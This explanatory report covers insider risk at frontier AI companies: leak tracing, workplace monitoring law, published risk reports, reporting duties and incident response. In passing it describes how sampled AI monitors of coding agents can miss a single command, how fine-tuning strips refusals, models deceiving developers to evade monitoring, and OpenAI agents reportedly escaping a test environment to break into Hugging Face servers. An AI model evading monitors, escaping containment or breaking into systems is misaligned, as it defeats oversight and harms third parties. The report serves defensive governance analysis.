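OpenAI reportedly uses a special version of ChatGPT to trace leaks to the press. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, which summarises a report by The Information, the security team gives the system a news article about the company's internal affairs. The system can search internal documents and employees' Slack and email messages. It looks for files or channels that contain the published information, then lists who had access to them. The Information's report relies on one unnamed person, and there is no public evidence that the tool has identified a leaker.

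Searching for the source of a known leak avoids part of the base-rate problem, because somebody did disclose the information. The list of people with access can still be very long. If 200 of a company's 4,000 employees could read the document behind an article, each would have a one in 200 chance of being the source, assuming that the leaker was one of them and nothing else distinguished them.

Comparing several leaks could narrow this down. If three articles drew on three documents, each open to a different random 5% of staff, only

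4,000 × 0.05³ = 0.5

employees would have access to all three by chance. One name on all three lists would then look very suspicious. But access is not random. Executives, their assistants and system administrators can open a great many documents, so they would appear on most lists whether or not they had spoken to a journalist. The search would also miss information that someone overheard at lunch.

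Some leakers act on conscience. A search with this tool cannot distinguish someone who sold a product plan from someone who exposed a safety problem, and it may discourage both.

### Privacy law and staff trust

The law usually lets employers monitor company equipment, within limits that vary by place. The United States has no comprehensive federal law on workplace privacy, according to Gelman and colleagues' 2026 review, and 28 states have their own laws. New York requires advance notice of electronic monitoring. A Maine law enacted in 2026 requires employers to tell staff what kinds of monitoring they use and to disclose monitoring to job interviewees. It also limits surveillance in employees' homes. Illinois prohibits employers from demanding access to employees' personal online accounts, so a company there probably couldn't order someone to open their own ChatGPT history.

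European regulators have imposed large fines for excessive monitoring. In 2023, France's data protection authority fined Amazon's French warehouse business €32 million for using handheld scanners to track how fast employees worked. The scanners were meant for processing parcels. Prompt logs are open to the same kind of reuse. A company might start recording prompts to catch leaked passwords, and managers might then want to use the logs to see who relies most on AI.

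Prompts can also be personal. An employee may ask an assistant how to request sick leave or reply to a hostile manager. Gelman and colleagues describe how the clothing company H&M was fined about €35 million for keeping records of German employees' health and family problems. A prompt log could accumulate the same kind of information without anyone intending to collect it.

Uber's system includes some protections. It removes passwords and other secrets from stored records where possible, restricts access to security staff and keeps the data for 13 months. Lawyers and privacy specialists reviewed the system before Uber deployed it. This retention period is long enough to investigate a slow theft, but it also means keeping more than a year of prompts from thousands of people who did nothing wrong.

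Monitoring may change how people work even when it is lawful. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 remote workers to sort images with help from AI recommendations. Workers followed the recommendations less often, and performed worse, when the person evaluating them could see how much they relied on AI. Staff who think their manager reads the log of an approved assistant might avoid it or use a personal account. In *Everyone’s using AI at work. Here’s how companies can keep data safe*, Goldman (2025) reports that the software company Ivanti found that nearly a third of people who use generative AI at work already hide it from management.

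Some critics argue that surveillance causes the misconduct it is supposed to prevent. People who feel distrusted may become resentful, and resentment is one motive for harming an employer. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites a 2019 study by Yost and colleagues in which electronic surveillance provoked resistance that correlated with stronger intentions to behave badly at work. This supports the argument, but people may not act on such intentions, and a correlation does not show that the resistance caused them.

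The usual reply is that the resentment depends on how a company monitors its staff. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* suggests that clear, open rules may reduce it, and Gelman and colleagues recommend focused monitoring rather than collecting everything. Monitoring can also reduce the number of violators who escape even if it causes some resentment. If a detector catches 90% of violators, resentment would have to increase their number from 3 to 30 before as many escaped as with no monitoring. But a violator may do a great deal of damage before the company catches them, so a much smaller increase could still make the company worse off.

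Telling staff exactly what triggers an alert would let an insider avoid setting one off. A company can still tell staff which systems it monitors, why, who may read the records and how long it keeps them, while keeping the detection thresholds and the locations of decoy files secret.

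## What companies disclose about insider defences and what the law requires

Public information about how well AI companies guard against their own staff comes from the companies' published reports, a few independent reviews and some press coverage. These sources give a fairly good picture of how companies stop staff from copying weights, but a poor one of how they control fine-tuning.

### Anthropic's risk reports

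In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says its security standard does not cover sophisticated insiders. The company protects its more capable models with a set of measures called ASL-3, which it designed to stop most non-state attackers and "unsophisticated insiders" from stealing weights. It says defending against sophisticated insiders "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

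Anthropic defines sophistication by access, regardless of skill, so an average engineer who can request an hour on a system that processes weights counts as sophisticated. Another appendix lists sophisticated insiders and people with persistent access as separate groups, so the exact boundary is unclear. Under either wording, the exclusion probably covers most of the people who could fine-tune a frontier model without approval.

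The excluded insiders still face obstacles. Staff with privileged cloud accounts must sign in again every hour, only approved devices can reach the weights, and technical controls stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's security perimeter. Automated systems check central logs for anomalies. Most of these controls would hinder an employee who tried to take a model out of the company. An engineer who retrained a model on the company's cluster and left it there would need a colleague's approval to access the weights and would have to avoid triggering the anomaly detection, but the other controls would barely hinder them.

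Anthropic discloses more figures about its monitoring of AI coding agents than about its monitoring of people. For more than 90% of employees, an AI supervisor checks at least 10% of the code edits and commands produced by Claude Code, the company's coding assistant. The supervisor looks for misbehaving models, but it might also catch some misbehaving staff, because an employee could use Claude Code to launch an unauthorised fine-tuning run.

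Each check covers the whole session so far. If the supervisor picks actions independently at a rate of 10%, the chance that it reviews a given action is

1 − 0.9ⁿ,

where n counts that action and all later ones in the session. With 19 more actions to follow, the chance is 88%. For the last command in a session it is only 10%, and one command is enough to start a training run.

The supervisor flags about 10,000 items a week. A second AI model discards common false alarms and summarises the rest. A researcher then reads the summaries and about 20 full transcripts each week. In a pilot test, the supervisor caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks, but Anthropic did not test the second model. If the second model discarded half of the real attacks the supervisor flagged, the combined detection rate would fall to about 46%.

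The report also includes an inventory of Anthropic's models, which lists the alignment of models that Anthropic or its customers have fine-tuned as "Not evaluated". Anthropic explains that people use these models on a small scale and that the most capable model fine-tuned in this way was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker current models. That is a sensible way to set priorities, but an unauthorised fine-tune of a stronger model would not appear in the inventory.

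In its August 2026 report, Anthropic argues that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. This category would presumably include a backdoor planted by an insider. According to The Next Web, the August report also disclosed the lapse in biological weapons filters on contractor traffic, which lasted until April 2026. Anthropic listed those filters among its protections in its February report, published during the lapse, so readers cannot tell from a published list of controls whether all of them are operating.

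### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company reviews a model before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. Its frontier training runs have no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

OpenAI introduced these measures mainly to contain models, but they also limit what insiders can do. The first review keeps most of the workforce away from unchecked models, and a training job without internet access cannot easily send data to an outside server. The reviews are less useful against a researcher who works on a model before the first review or fine-tunes an approved one, and the halt order works only for runs that somebody knows about.

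Delaney and colleagues point out that the safety frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind both mention internal risks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards that withstand malicious actors inside and outside the company. The passage Delaney and colleagues quote from Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework concerns internal deployments in which a model might undermine human control, which is a danger from the model rather than from an employee.

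### What outsiders found

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed parts of Anthropic's August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

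The review was about models and did not measure how well Anthropic monitors its staff. But a company that struggles to notice a coding agent doing something odd may also struggle to notice an employee using the agent to do the same thing. The review also shows that redaction can make a company's defences look better than they are, even if the company has honest reasons for redacting.

The terms of the review were restrictive. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could redact their text or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and they did not change their conclusions. The terms were better for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic supplied extensive non-public data and could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any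 redactions and say whether a finding depended significantly on the missing material. That review concerned AI that speeds up research, but the same terms would suit a review of insider defences, where much of the evidence has to stay secret.

OpenAI has invited four organisations, including METR, to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the arrangements include discussions with employees. These discussions could be especially useful for assessing insider risk, because a researcher may know about an informally shared checkpoint that isn't recorded in any company document.

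Most of what the public knows about staff access at OpenAI comes from a Reuters investigation, published by AsiaOne as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Five people familiar with the company's practices told Reuters that employees had raised security concerns with its leaders and board since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. They said OpenAI kept most of its code in one large repository, so anyone with access to it could see technical details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack.

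The repository's size and complexity may once have protected it, but an AI agent can now search that much material quickly. Internal assistants also make documents easier for insiders to search. According to a court filing that AsiaOne describes, Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging a conference room, used OpenAI's staff tool to look for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. He also allegedly asked it which officials were likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers.

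OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security, including protection against insiders. It said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the main repository does not contain model weights. Reuters' sources had also said that nobody regularly reviewed the security of the internal environments used to test models. OpenAI says its internal tools now get regular reviews, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026). The company added that a quarter of its product engineers had taken part in a recent effort to find and fix weaknesses.

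These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the sources mostly described past practice and OpenAI mostly described the present. A repository without weights can also still hold training code that a competitor would want. If the sources are right, the broad access mattered more for leakage through prompts than for unauthorised fine-tuning, because an employee who can read code can paste it into a prompt, but retraining a model requires weights and computing power.

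### Means, motive and opportunity

Delaney and colleagues want companies to report on insiders in a common format. Each company would write a safety case, a structured argument that using a model internally is acceptably safe. The safety case would cover misbehaving models and insiders separately, considering three factors for each.

| Factor | Question about insiders | Evidence to report |
|---|---|---|
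| Means | Could an insider do serious harm with the model? | Tests of how much it helps with biological, chemical or cyber attacks compared with public models; whether it refuses harmful requests from staff |
| Motive | Is anyone inclined to? | Background checks for high-risk roles; security violations, malicious or not; how the company handles worrying behaviour, and how many people it flagged |
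| Opportunity | Could they do it undetected? | Numbers of people at each level of access; logging and anomaly detection; approvals by several people; simulated insider attacks; past breaches |

The access figures would include people who can reach the weights of retired models that are still highly capable. Companies would separately count everyone who can use model versions with reduced safeguards.

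The usefulness of the evidence on means also depends on how many people have fine-tuning access. A model's refusals offer some protection against staff who can only prompt it, but little against those who can fine-tune it. Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten examples. For staff who can fine-tune the model, the company should report what it can do without its refusals.

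Delaney and colleagues suggest judging an internal model by how much risk it adds beyond that of public models. This works for misuse. If an insider could get the same help with a cyberattack from a public chatbot, the internal model adds little risk. The comparison is less helpful for sabotage, because if an insider plants a flaw in the company's coding assistant, the harm to customers does not depend on what other models can do.

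A low number of flagged employees may mean that a company is safe or that it isn't looking very hard. Google had flagged Linwei Ding once before an outside tip about him, but it closed the case. To interpret the number of flags, a regulator would also need results from tests of how often the company catches a simulated insider.

Under the scheme, a company would also update its safety case within 14 days if new evidence undermined it, and otherwise report every three months. An unauthorised copy of a model with its refusals removed could trigger an update, but only after the company had found it.

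### Whether insider reports should be public

Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies describe their insider defences to regulators in a confidential annex. They argue that a malicious employee could exploit details of vetting, access rules and monitoring, and companies rarely publish the results of simulated attacks for the same reason.

This is a strong argument for keeping detection methods secret. Anthropic's published 10% sampling rate, for instance, might encourage an employee to risk a single command. The argument is weaker for withholding totals, such as how many people can fine-tune the newest model. An insider gains little from learning whether that number is 60 or 6,000, because they already know whether they have access. A foreign intelligence service might find the number mildly useful, but could probably learn more from staff profiles on professional networking sites.

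Publication would let customers, investors and prospective employees compare companies, and let researchers challenge weak claims. A confidential filing leaves this to the regulator. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that reporting is only as valuable as a regulator's ability to assess it, and a small state office may have no staff who have managed a training cluster.

Voluntary publication has produced some useful admissions. The blogger thezvi was at first sceptical of risk reports, but concluded in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic was revealing a lot it did not have to, some of it alarming. Other companies may not follow, because a company that volunteers its failures can look worse than a competitor that keeps quiet. Requiring every developer to publish the same few figures would reduce that disadvantage.

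Companies could reasonably publish the number of people at each access level, the number of confirmed violations and whether fine-tuning runs need approval. They would give detection thresholds, vetting criteria and unfixed weaknesses to the regulator confidentially. An outside reviewer could then say publicly whether the confidential part changed its conclusions, as METR could in November.

### Duties in California, New York and the EU

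California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act are state laws. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Duties that bear on insiders | Deadline for reporting incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
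| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework that covers internal use and the security of unreleased weights; report regularly on risks from internal use | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect in January 2027 | Substantially the same as SB 53 | 72 hours |
| EU Code | Binding only on signatories; the AI Act's duties for these models began in August 2025 | Protect against insider threats; describe security measures and internal uses to the European AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

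SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its most extensive requirements apply to large developers. These developers must explain in their frameworks how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by internal or external parties. This is the closest any of these rules comes to mentioning unauthorised fine-tuning. Large developers must also report on risks from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. But Delaney and colleagues note that neither state sets a minimum standard for the framework.

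The EU Code goes further by requiring protection against insiders, but the AI Act itself may not cover models that a company uses only internally. Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders is hard to reconcile with the Code's requirement, although the Code does not demand perfect protection. Anthropic says it uses separate documents to address legal requirements that go beyond its risk report.

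OpenAI also keeps separate documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced a framework to explain how its practices match California's law and the EU Code. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that the company's older Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. Readers therefore have to check both the safety policy and the legal one to learn what either company has promised about insiders.

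The EU Code's clause on insider threats also covers AI models that copy themselves out of a company or commit sabotage. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that the US government should treat models with access to sensitive systems as possible insiders.

### Which violations a company must report

Under SB 53, unauthorised access to model weights, or their modification or theft, is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If an engineer, without approval, fine-tuned a company's newest checkpoint to write marketing copy, the company would not have to report it. The company also would not have to report a fine-tuning run that removed a model's refusals, unless someone was killed or injured or a catastrophic risk caused other harm.

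The law's wording also makes it debatable whether the engineer modified any weights. Fine-tuning usually leaves the original checkpoint unchanged, so a company could argue that the engineer changed only a copy. That reading would defeat much of the law's purpose, since people would use the altered copy.

One part of California's definition does not require an injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A model that an insider had trained to hide its behaviour from the company's monitors might qualify. If so, the company would have to report that behaviour regardless of who had trained the model.

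Suppose an engineer pastes an unreleased training script and the results of secret safety tests into another company's chatbot. This could be a serious commercial loss, but SB 53 does not require an incident report because no weights have been changed or taken out of the company. If the prompt also contained a password for the storage system and a thief used it to copy the weights, California would still not require a report of the theft itself unless it resulted in death or injury. New York's law has substantially the same text, so both examples should have the same result there, though the deadline for reporting incidents that do qualify is shorter.

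The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Neither the marketing run nor the pasted script would normally meet this definition. The stolen password might be treated differently than in California, because the Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of weights.

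In Europe, whether a company must report a leak can also depend on whether it involves personal data. If a support team fine-tunes a model on real customer complaints and the model then reveals them to strangers, the company may have infringed the customers' fundamental rights. Separately, Europe's general data protection law normally gives a company 72 hours to notify the regulator after learning of a personal data breach. An employee who pasted the same complaints into a personal chatbot account could also trigger that deadline. No equivalent rule covers leaks of an AI company's own secrets, such as a training method.

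In California, the published framework may matter more than the incident-reporting rules. A large developer must follow its own framework, and the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. If a company has promised that a second person will approve every fine-tuning run on an unreleased model, repeatedly ignoring that promise could break the law even if no single run is reportable. A company that described its controls only in general terms would be harder to penalise, so companies have a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

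## Investigating a violation and responding consistently

A company must establish what happened before it can fairly report or penalise a violation. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) set out the current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*. Their definition of an incident includes violations of an organisation's own security policies. An unapproved fine-tuning run that breaks such a policy is therefore an incident even if the resulting model is harmless.

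Their examples of incidents all involve an attacker, such as someone who deploys ransomware. But in an insider case, the suspect is a colleague who may be innocent and soon back at work. The *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* (2020), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), therefore recommends that a team from several departments, including security, human resources and legal, assess such cases.

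### An unapproved fine-tuning run

Suppose that on Monday morning a company compares its approvals with the cluster's log and finds an unapproved job from Friday evening. The job started from an unreleased checkpoint, ran for three hours and saved a new model. The researcher who ran it may have forgotten to request approval, and for most jobs the investigator should just ask the researcher what happened. This job used unreleased weights, so the investigator should secure the evidence first, in case the question prompts the researcher to delete it.

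The investigator copies the scheduler's log, the storage log, the training script and the dataset to a system the researcher cannot reach, and hashes the copies so that anyone can later check that they haven't been altered. Under NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which Nelson and colleagues use to organise their advice, investigators are also expected to record their own actions. This record protects the researcher too, because a reviewer can use it to distinguish the investigator's changes to a file from the researcher's.

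Next, the investigator quarantines the new checkpoint by removing it from everywhere it could be loaded. They keep one sealed copy, since deleting the model would destroy the best evidence of what the run did, including any evidence that it did nothing bad. At the same time, the researcher should temporarily lose access to the training systems but stay on full pay, with no finding of guilt. The suspension should also cover their building badge and laptop, because an employee who has lost network access may still be able to destroy evidence. Linwei Ding deleted files the morning after Google suspended his network access.

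The model may already have affected others. Suppose two colleagues copied it over the weekend and trained it further. A third used it to write 20,000 practice answers, then trained a clean checkpoint on them in an approved run. Tracing parent checkpoints would find the first two models but miss the third, which has an approved parent. A model can pick up hidden behaviour from another model's text, even from lists of numbers, so the search has to cover text as well:

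1. Start a list with the suspect checkpoint.
2. Add every model that anyone trained from a model on the list.
3. Add every dataset that a model on the list helped to write or score, and every model trained on that data.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until nothing new appears.

In this case, the final list contains four models and one dataset. The search works only if each dataset's lineage record identifies the model that generated it. If the record gave only the dataset's hash, the investigator would have to ask people which model generated it.

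Auditors then examine all four models, but a clean result is only mildly reassuring. Suppose there is a 20% chance that one of the later models has inherited harmful behaviour. Suppose also that the audit catches 56% of harmful models and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, as the best single auditing agent did in Egler and colleagues' experiment. After a clean audit, the chance that the model is harmful is still

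(0.2 × 0.44) / (0.2 × 0.44 + 0.8 × 0.99) ≈ 0.10.

If the model took three hours to train, the company should withdraw it and repeat the run from a clean checkpoint, whatever the audit finds. Rolling back a model that half the staff use would be much more disruptive, so a longer audit may be worthwhile before doing so. In either case, someone should check the older checkpoint's hash before anyone relies on it.

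Investigators should read the logs before the main interview but still hold it within days, because the researcher may be innocent and unable to work in the meantime. One person asks open questions, such as what the run was for and who else has the model, while another takes notes. The investigators then compare the answers with the full records. In Ding's case, Google accepted his assurances before it searched the full records.

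Investigators can close the incident when they have cleared or withdrawn every model on the list, fixed the weakness that allowed the run, and recorded a decision about the researcher. They should start sharing lessons before then. Nelson and colleagues note that recovery now often takes weeks or months, and they recommend sharing lessons as soon as someone identifies them. If an investigator discovers that the scheduler accepts jobs without a project number, the cluster team can fix that the same day.

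### A training script in an outside chatbot

Suppose an engineer pastes a 300-line training script into a personal chatbot account at 4 p.m. on Thursday. The company's DLP software logs the paste but doesn't block it, and an analyst sees the alert at 10 a.m. on Friday. The script contains a working key to the company's storage system.

In *Public AI App Data Exposure*, Jungco (2026) advises companies to verify the exposure, preserve evidence, contain the risks and assess whether they must notify anyone. If the pasted key still works, the analyst should replace it before taking the other steps, because replacing it takes minutes and does no harm if the alert turns out to be false. Investigators can then examine every use of the old key from the paste, 18 hours before the alert, until the replacement took effect.

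Investigators next need the exact text the engineer entered. The DLP log may hold only a fragment, and the engineer's memory is unreliable, so the best source is usually the conversation. The company may have no right to demand access to a personal account, but it can ask the engineer to export the conversation. An engineer who expects to be fired for admitting a mistake is less likely to agree.

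Investigators should also find out:

- whether the provider's terms allowed it to train on conversations, and whether the engineer had switched this off at the time;
- how long the provider keeps conversations, including deleted ones;
- whether the engineer had shared the conversation through a public link, which would let others read it.

Once the company has saved a copy as evidence, the engineer deletes the conversation and asks the provider to confirm the deletion. The request should come from the engineer because the provider may not act on a letter from anyone but the account holder. Deletion may take weeks, may exclude data the provider must keep for legal reasons, and cannot remove the script's influence from a model already trained on it. The company should therefore record the script as disclosed, even after the provider confirms deletion.

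The last decision is whom to notify. If the company owns the whole script, it may have nobody outside to tell. If the script includes a partner's code, the contract with that partner may require notice. If the engineer also pasted customer records, the legal time limit for reporting a personal data breach may already have started.

A leak through an internal assistant needs a different response. If the assistant shows a new employee a restricted legal memo, the employee has probably done nothing wrong by asking a question. The company should correct the permissions, search the query log for others who saw the memo, and ask them to keep it confidential.

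### What a consistent response requires

A consistent company applies rules it wrote before the violation. The same facts lead to the same range of outcomes, whatever the person's rank or usefulness. Someone other than the investigators chooses the penalty and records the reasons, and the employee can appeal to a person who had no part in the decision.

CERT's *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats* (2022) also recommends clear, consistently enforced policies, partly because people may lash out at an employer they believe has treated them unjustly. A range of outcomes is better than one fixed penalty, since no rule can anticipate every circumstance. But the person deciding should base the outcome on what the employee did, not on how hard that employee would be to replace.

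The table below is one way to grade a violation by adding four scores.

| Factor | Lowest score | Middle score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | 0: honest mistake or unclear rule | 2: knowingly broke the rule but meant no harm | 6: meant to harm the company or profit at its expense |
| Foreseeable harm | 0: none beyond the time spent checking | 1: repairable, such as models to retrain | 2: lasting, such as customers' data outside the company |
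| Repetition | 0: first violation | 1: second within two years | 2: third or later within two years |
| Reporting | −1: reported it before the company asked | 0: answered honestly when asked | 1: lied or destroyed evidence |

The company gives extra training for a total of 1 or less, a written warning for 2, and a final warning plus six months without the relevant access for 3 or 4. At 5 or more, it dismisses the person and considers legal action. Malicious intent scores 6 so that self-reporting cannot bring the total below 5.

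Four invented cases show how this works:

| Case | Intent | Harm | Repetition | Reporting | Total | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A star researcher trains the refusals out of an unreleased model to save time, shares it with colleagues and admits it when asked | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | Final warning; six months without access |
| A contractor does the same | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | The same |
| A support worker pastes customers' complaints into a personal chatbot account, thinking it is the company's, and reports it that afternoon | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 | Extra training |
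| An engineer secretly retrains the staff coding assistant to refuse work on a contract they consider unethical, then falsifies the lineage record | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 | Dismissal |

Managers can test whether their response is consistent by comparing how they would treat a contractor and a star researcher for the same violation. Taking the researcher off the training cluster for six months might delay a launch, while ending the contractor's assignment takes one email. If managers think the contractor deserves dismissal, they should be prepared to dismiss the researcher too. Rank can be relevant when it bears on the facts. A team leader who wrote the approval rule cannot plausibly claim to have misunderstood it, but a contractor in their first week might.

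The engineer's case is the most debatable, because the engineer acted on conscience but colleagues relied on a secretly altered assistant. Taking the same objection to the board or a regulator would have broken no rule in this table. The company should check whether the law protects an act before grading it, since a protected disclosure should receive no penalty.

The scores are arbitrary, and another company might reasonably weigh harm more heavily. The table uses foreseeable harm because actual harm depends partly on luck. Two engineers who each paste a script containing a live key have behaved equally badly, even if a thief finds only one of the keys.

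Counting outcomes is a poor way to check whether a company applies its rules consistently. Suppose it dismisses one of six researchers and four of six contractors for similar violations. If it had chosen the five people at random, there would still be about a 12% chance that at most one was a researcher. With so few cases, an outside reviewer would learn more from comparing the recorded reasons for each decision.

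### Certainty and severity of punishment

Penalties deter partly through certainty, the chance that a violation is punished, and partly through severity. In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, a review of research on crime, Nagin (2013) concluded that the likelihood of arrest deters crime much more clearly than longer sentences do. Employees are not typical offenders, but some workplace studies also measured actual behaviour.

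*Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) describes a field experiment at a telephone fundraising company that paid staff more when they reported more successful calls. Staff could cheat by reporting donations that nobody had promised. The researchers varied how many of these false reports the company appeared to detect. When checking seemed to weaken, a significant share of staff cheated more, but a substantial share did not change their behaviour. Those who cheated more tended to consider the employer unfair and uncaring.

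*Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015) studied 392 restaurants that began using software to detect staff theft at different times. It compared changes at restaurants that had adopted the software with changes at those that had not yet done so, and estimated that the software reduced detectable theft by about 22%. Most of the reduction came from existing staff changing their behaviour rather than from dishonest staff leaving. The restaurants chose when to adopt the software, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would provide.

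Research on security rules is closer to the subject but usually measures what employees say they would do. D'Arcy, Hovav and Galletta (2009) surveyed 269 computer users at eight companies and found that the perceived severity of penalties discouraged misuse more than their certainty did. By contrast, a survey of 312 employees published by Herath and Rao the same year found that employees who thought detection was more likely were more willing to follow security rules, while those who expected harsher penalties were less willing.

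*A Meta-Analysis of Deterrence Theory in Information Security Policy Compliance Research* (Trang and Brendel, 2019) may explain some of the disagreement. It found that penalties have an overall effect, but that deterrence theory predicts malicious violations better than careless ones. This makes sense because someone who has not noticed that a document is confidential does not weigh the penalty for pasting it.

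An AI company should probably invest in detection before increasing its penalties. It is well placed to detect unauthorised fine-tuning because it can compare every job with a list of approvals. For prompts, a warning that appears while an employee is pasting data may do more to prevent leaks than a dismissal they hear about months later.

### Unfair treatment as a cause of insider harm

*Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (Greenberg, 1990) examines theft at a manufacturer that temporarily cut pay by 15% at two of its plants. At one, managers explained the reasons at length and expressed regret, while staff at the other got a short, impersonal announcement. Theft more than doubled at the plant with the short announcement. It rose much less where managers had explained the cut, and stayed roughly level at a third plant with no pay cut.

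The study measured theft directly, but it covered only three plants, which may have differed in other ways, and it concerned pay rather than discipline. Still, it suggests that recorded reasons have practical value, since the same bad news led to less theft when managers explained it properly.

Colquitt and colleagues (2001) combined 183 studies of fairness at work in *Justice at the Millennium*. Perceived fairness had correlations of around −0.3 with negative reactions such as theft and retaliation, so it accounts for about 9% (0.3 squared) of the variation in those reactions. This link is moderate, and part of it may arise because people who have behaved badly justify it by calling their employer unfair.

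The US Secret Service and CERT examined 49 cases of computer sabotage by insiders for their *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005), and found that a specific event, usually a dismissal or dispute at work, had triggered 92% of them. However, the study had no comparison group. Many people have disputes with their employers and very few sabotage anything, so a company that treated every aggrieved employee as a suspect would be wrong nearly every time.

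### Whether strict penalties drive mistakes underground

One objection to consistent enforcement is that staff will hide their mistakes. A company relies on employees to report many leaks, especially those on personal devices, and a frightened employee may say nothing while a stolen key still works.

Research in hospitals gives the objection some support. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said than Done* (1996), Edmondson compared eight nursing units and found that those with better leadership had more recorded drug errors. She attributed this to their nurses being more willing to discuss mistakes, so the units probably recorded a larger share of their errors. Eight units is a small sample, but the finding suggests that a team should not be judged by how few violations it reports.

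In Denmark, a 2001 law required air traffic controllers to report incidents, kept the reports confidential and protected controllers from punishment. The air traffic service received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. Because Denmark introduced the duty to report and the protection together, it is unclear how much the protection contributed to the increase.

A strict policy that discourages reporting must prevent enough leaks to make up for the lost reports. Suppose staff accidentally leak something 100 times a month, and monitoring catches 30 of these leaks. If staff report 40% of the other 70, the company never learns about 42. If harsher penalties cut reporting to 10%, it never learns about 63. The policy would have to prevent a third of all leaks to bring that number back down to 42, which seems unlikely because penalties do little to deter accidents.

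A company should apply the rules every time but keep the consequences of honest mistakes light. Similarly, American pilots who promptly report an accidental violation to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, but this protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. The grading table follows the same principle, so the support worker who reported the leaked complaints gets only extra training. An employee might report a knowing violation just before the company discovers it, but the one-point credit for reporting reduces the penalty without removing it.

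### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang is a hard case because the two sides disagree about both what happened and the penalty. All three worked on safety, Korbak and Balesni as researchers and Wang as a programme manager. The dismissals became public on 1 October 2026, when OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information*). An unnamed person told Bloomberg that the three had given company details, including some about how OpenAI's systems are built, to an outside group that tests AI models.

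In July, OpenAI disclosed a serious incident in which its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak was the technical point of contact for METR, and Balesni also worked on OpenAI's own investigation.

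Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied that "talking to METR was my job". Wang says the company's stated reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not completed her request to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In a joint letter, they said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

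OpenAI says a "thorough investigation" found violations of "clear policies", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not link the dismissals to the communication with METR or the Hugging Face incident. It also denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. OpenAI has not published the policies or said what each person did.

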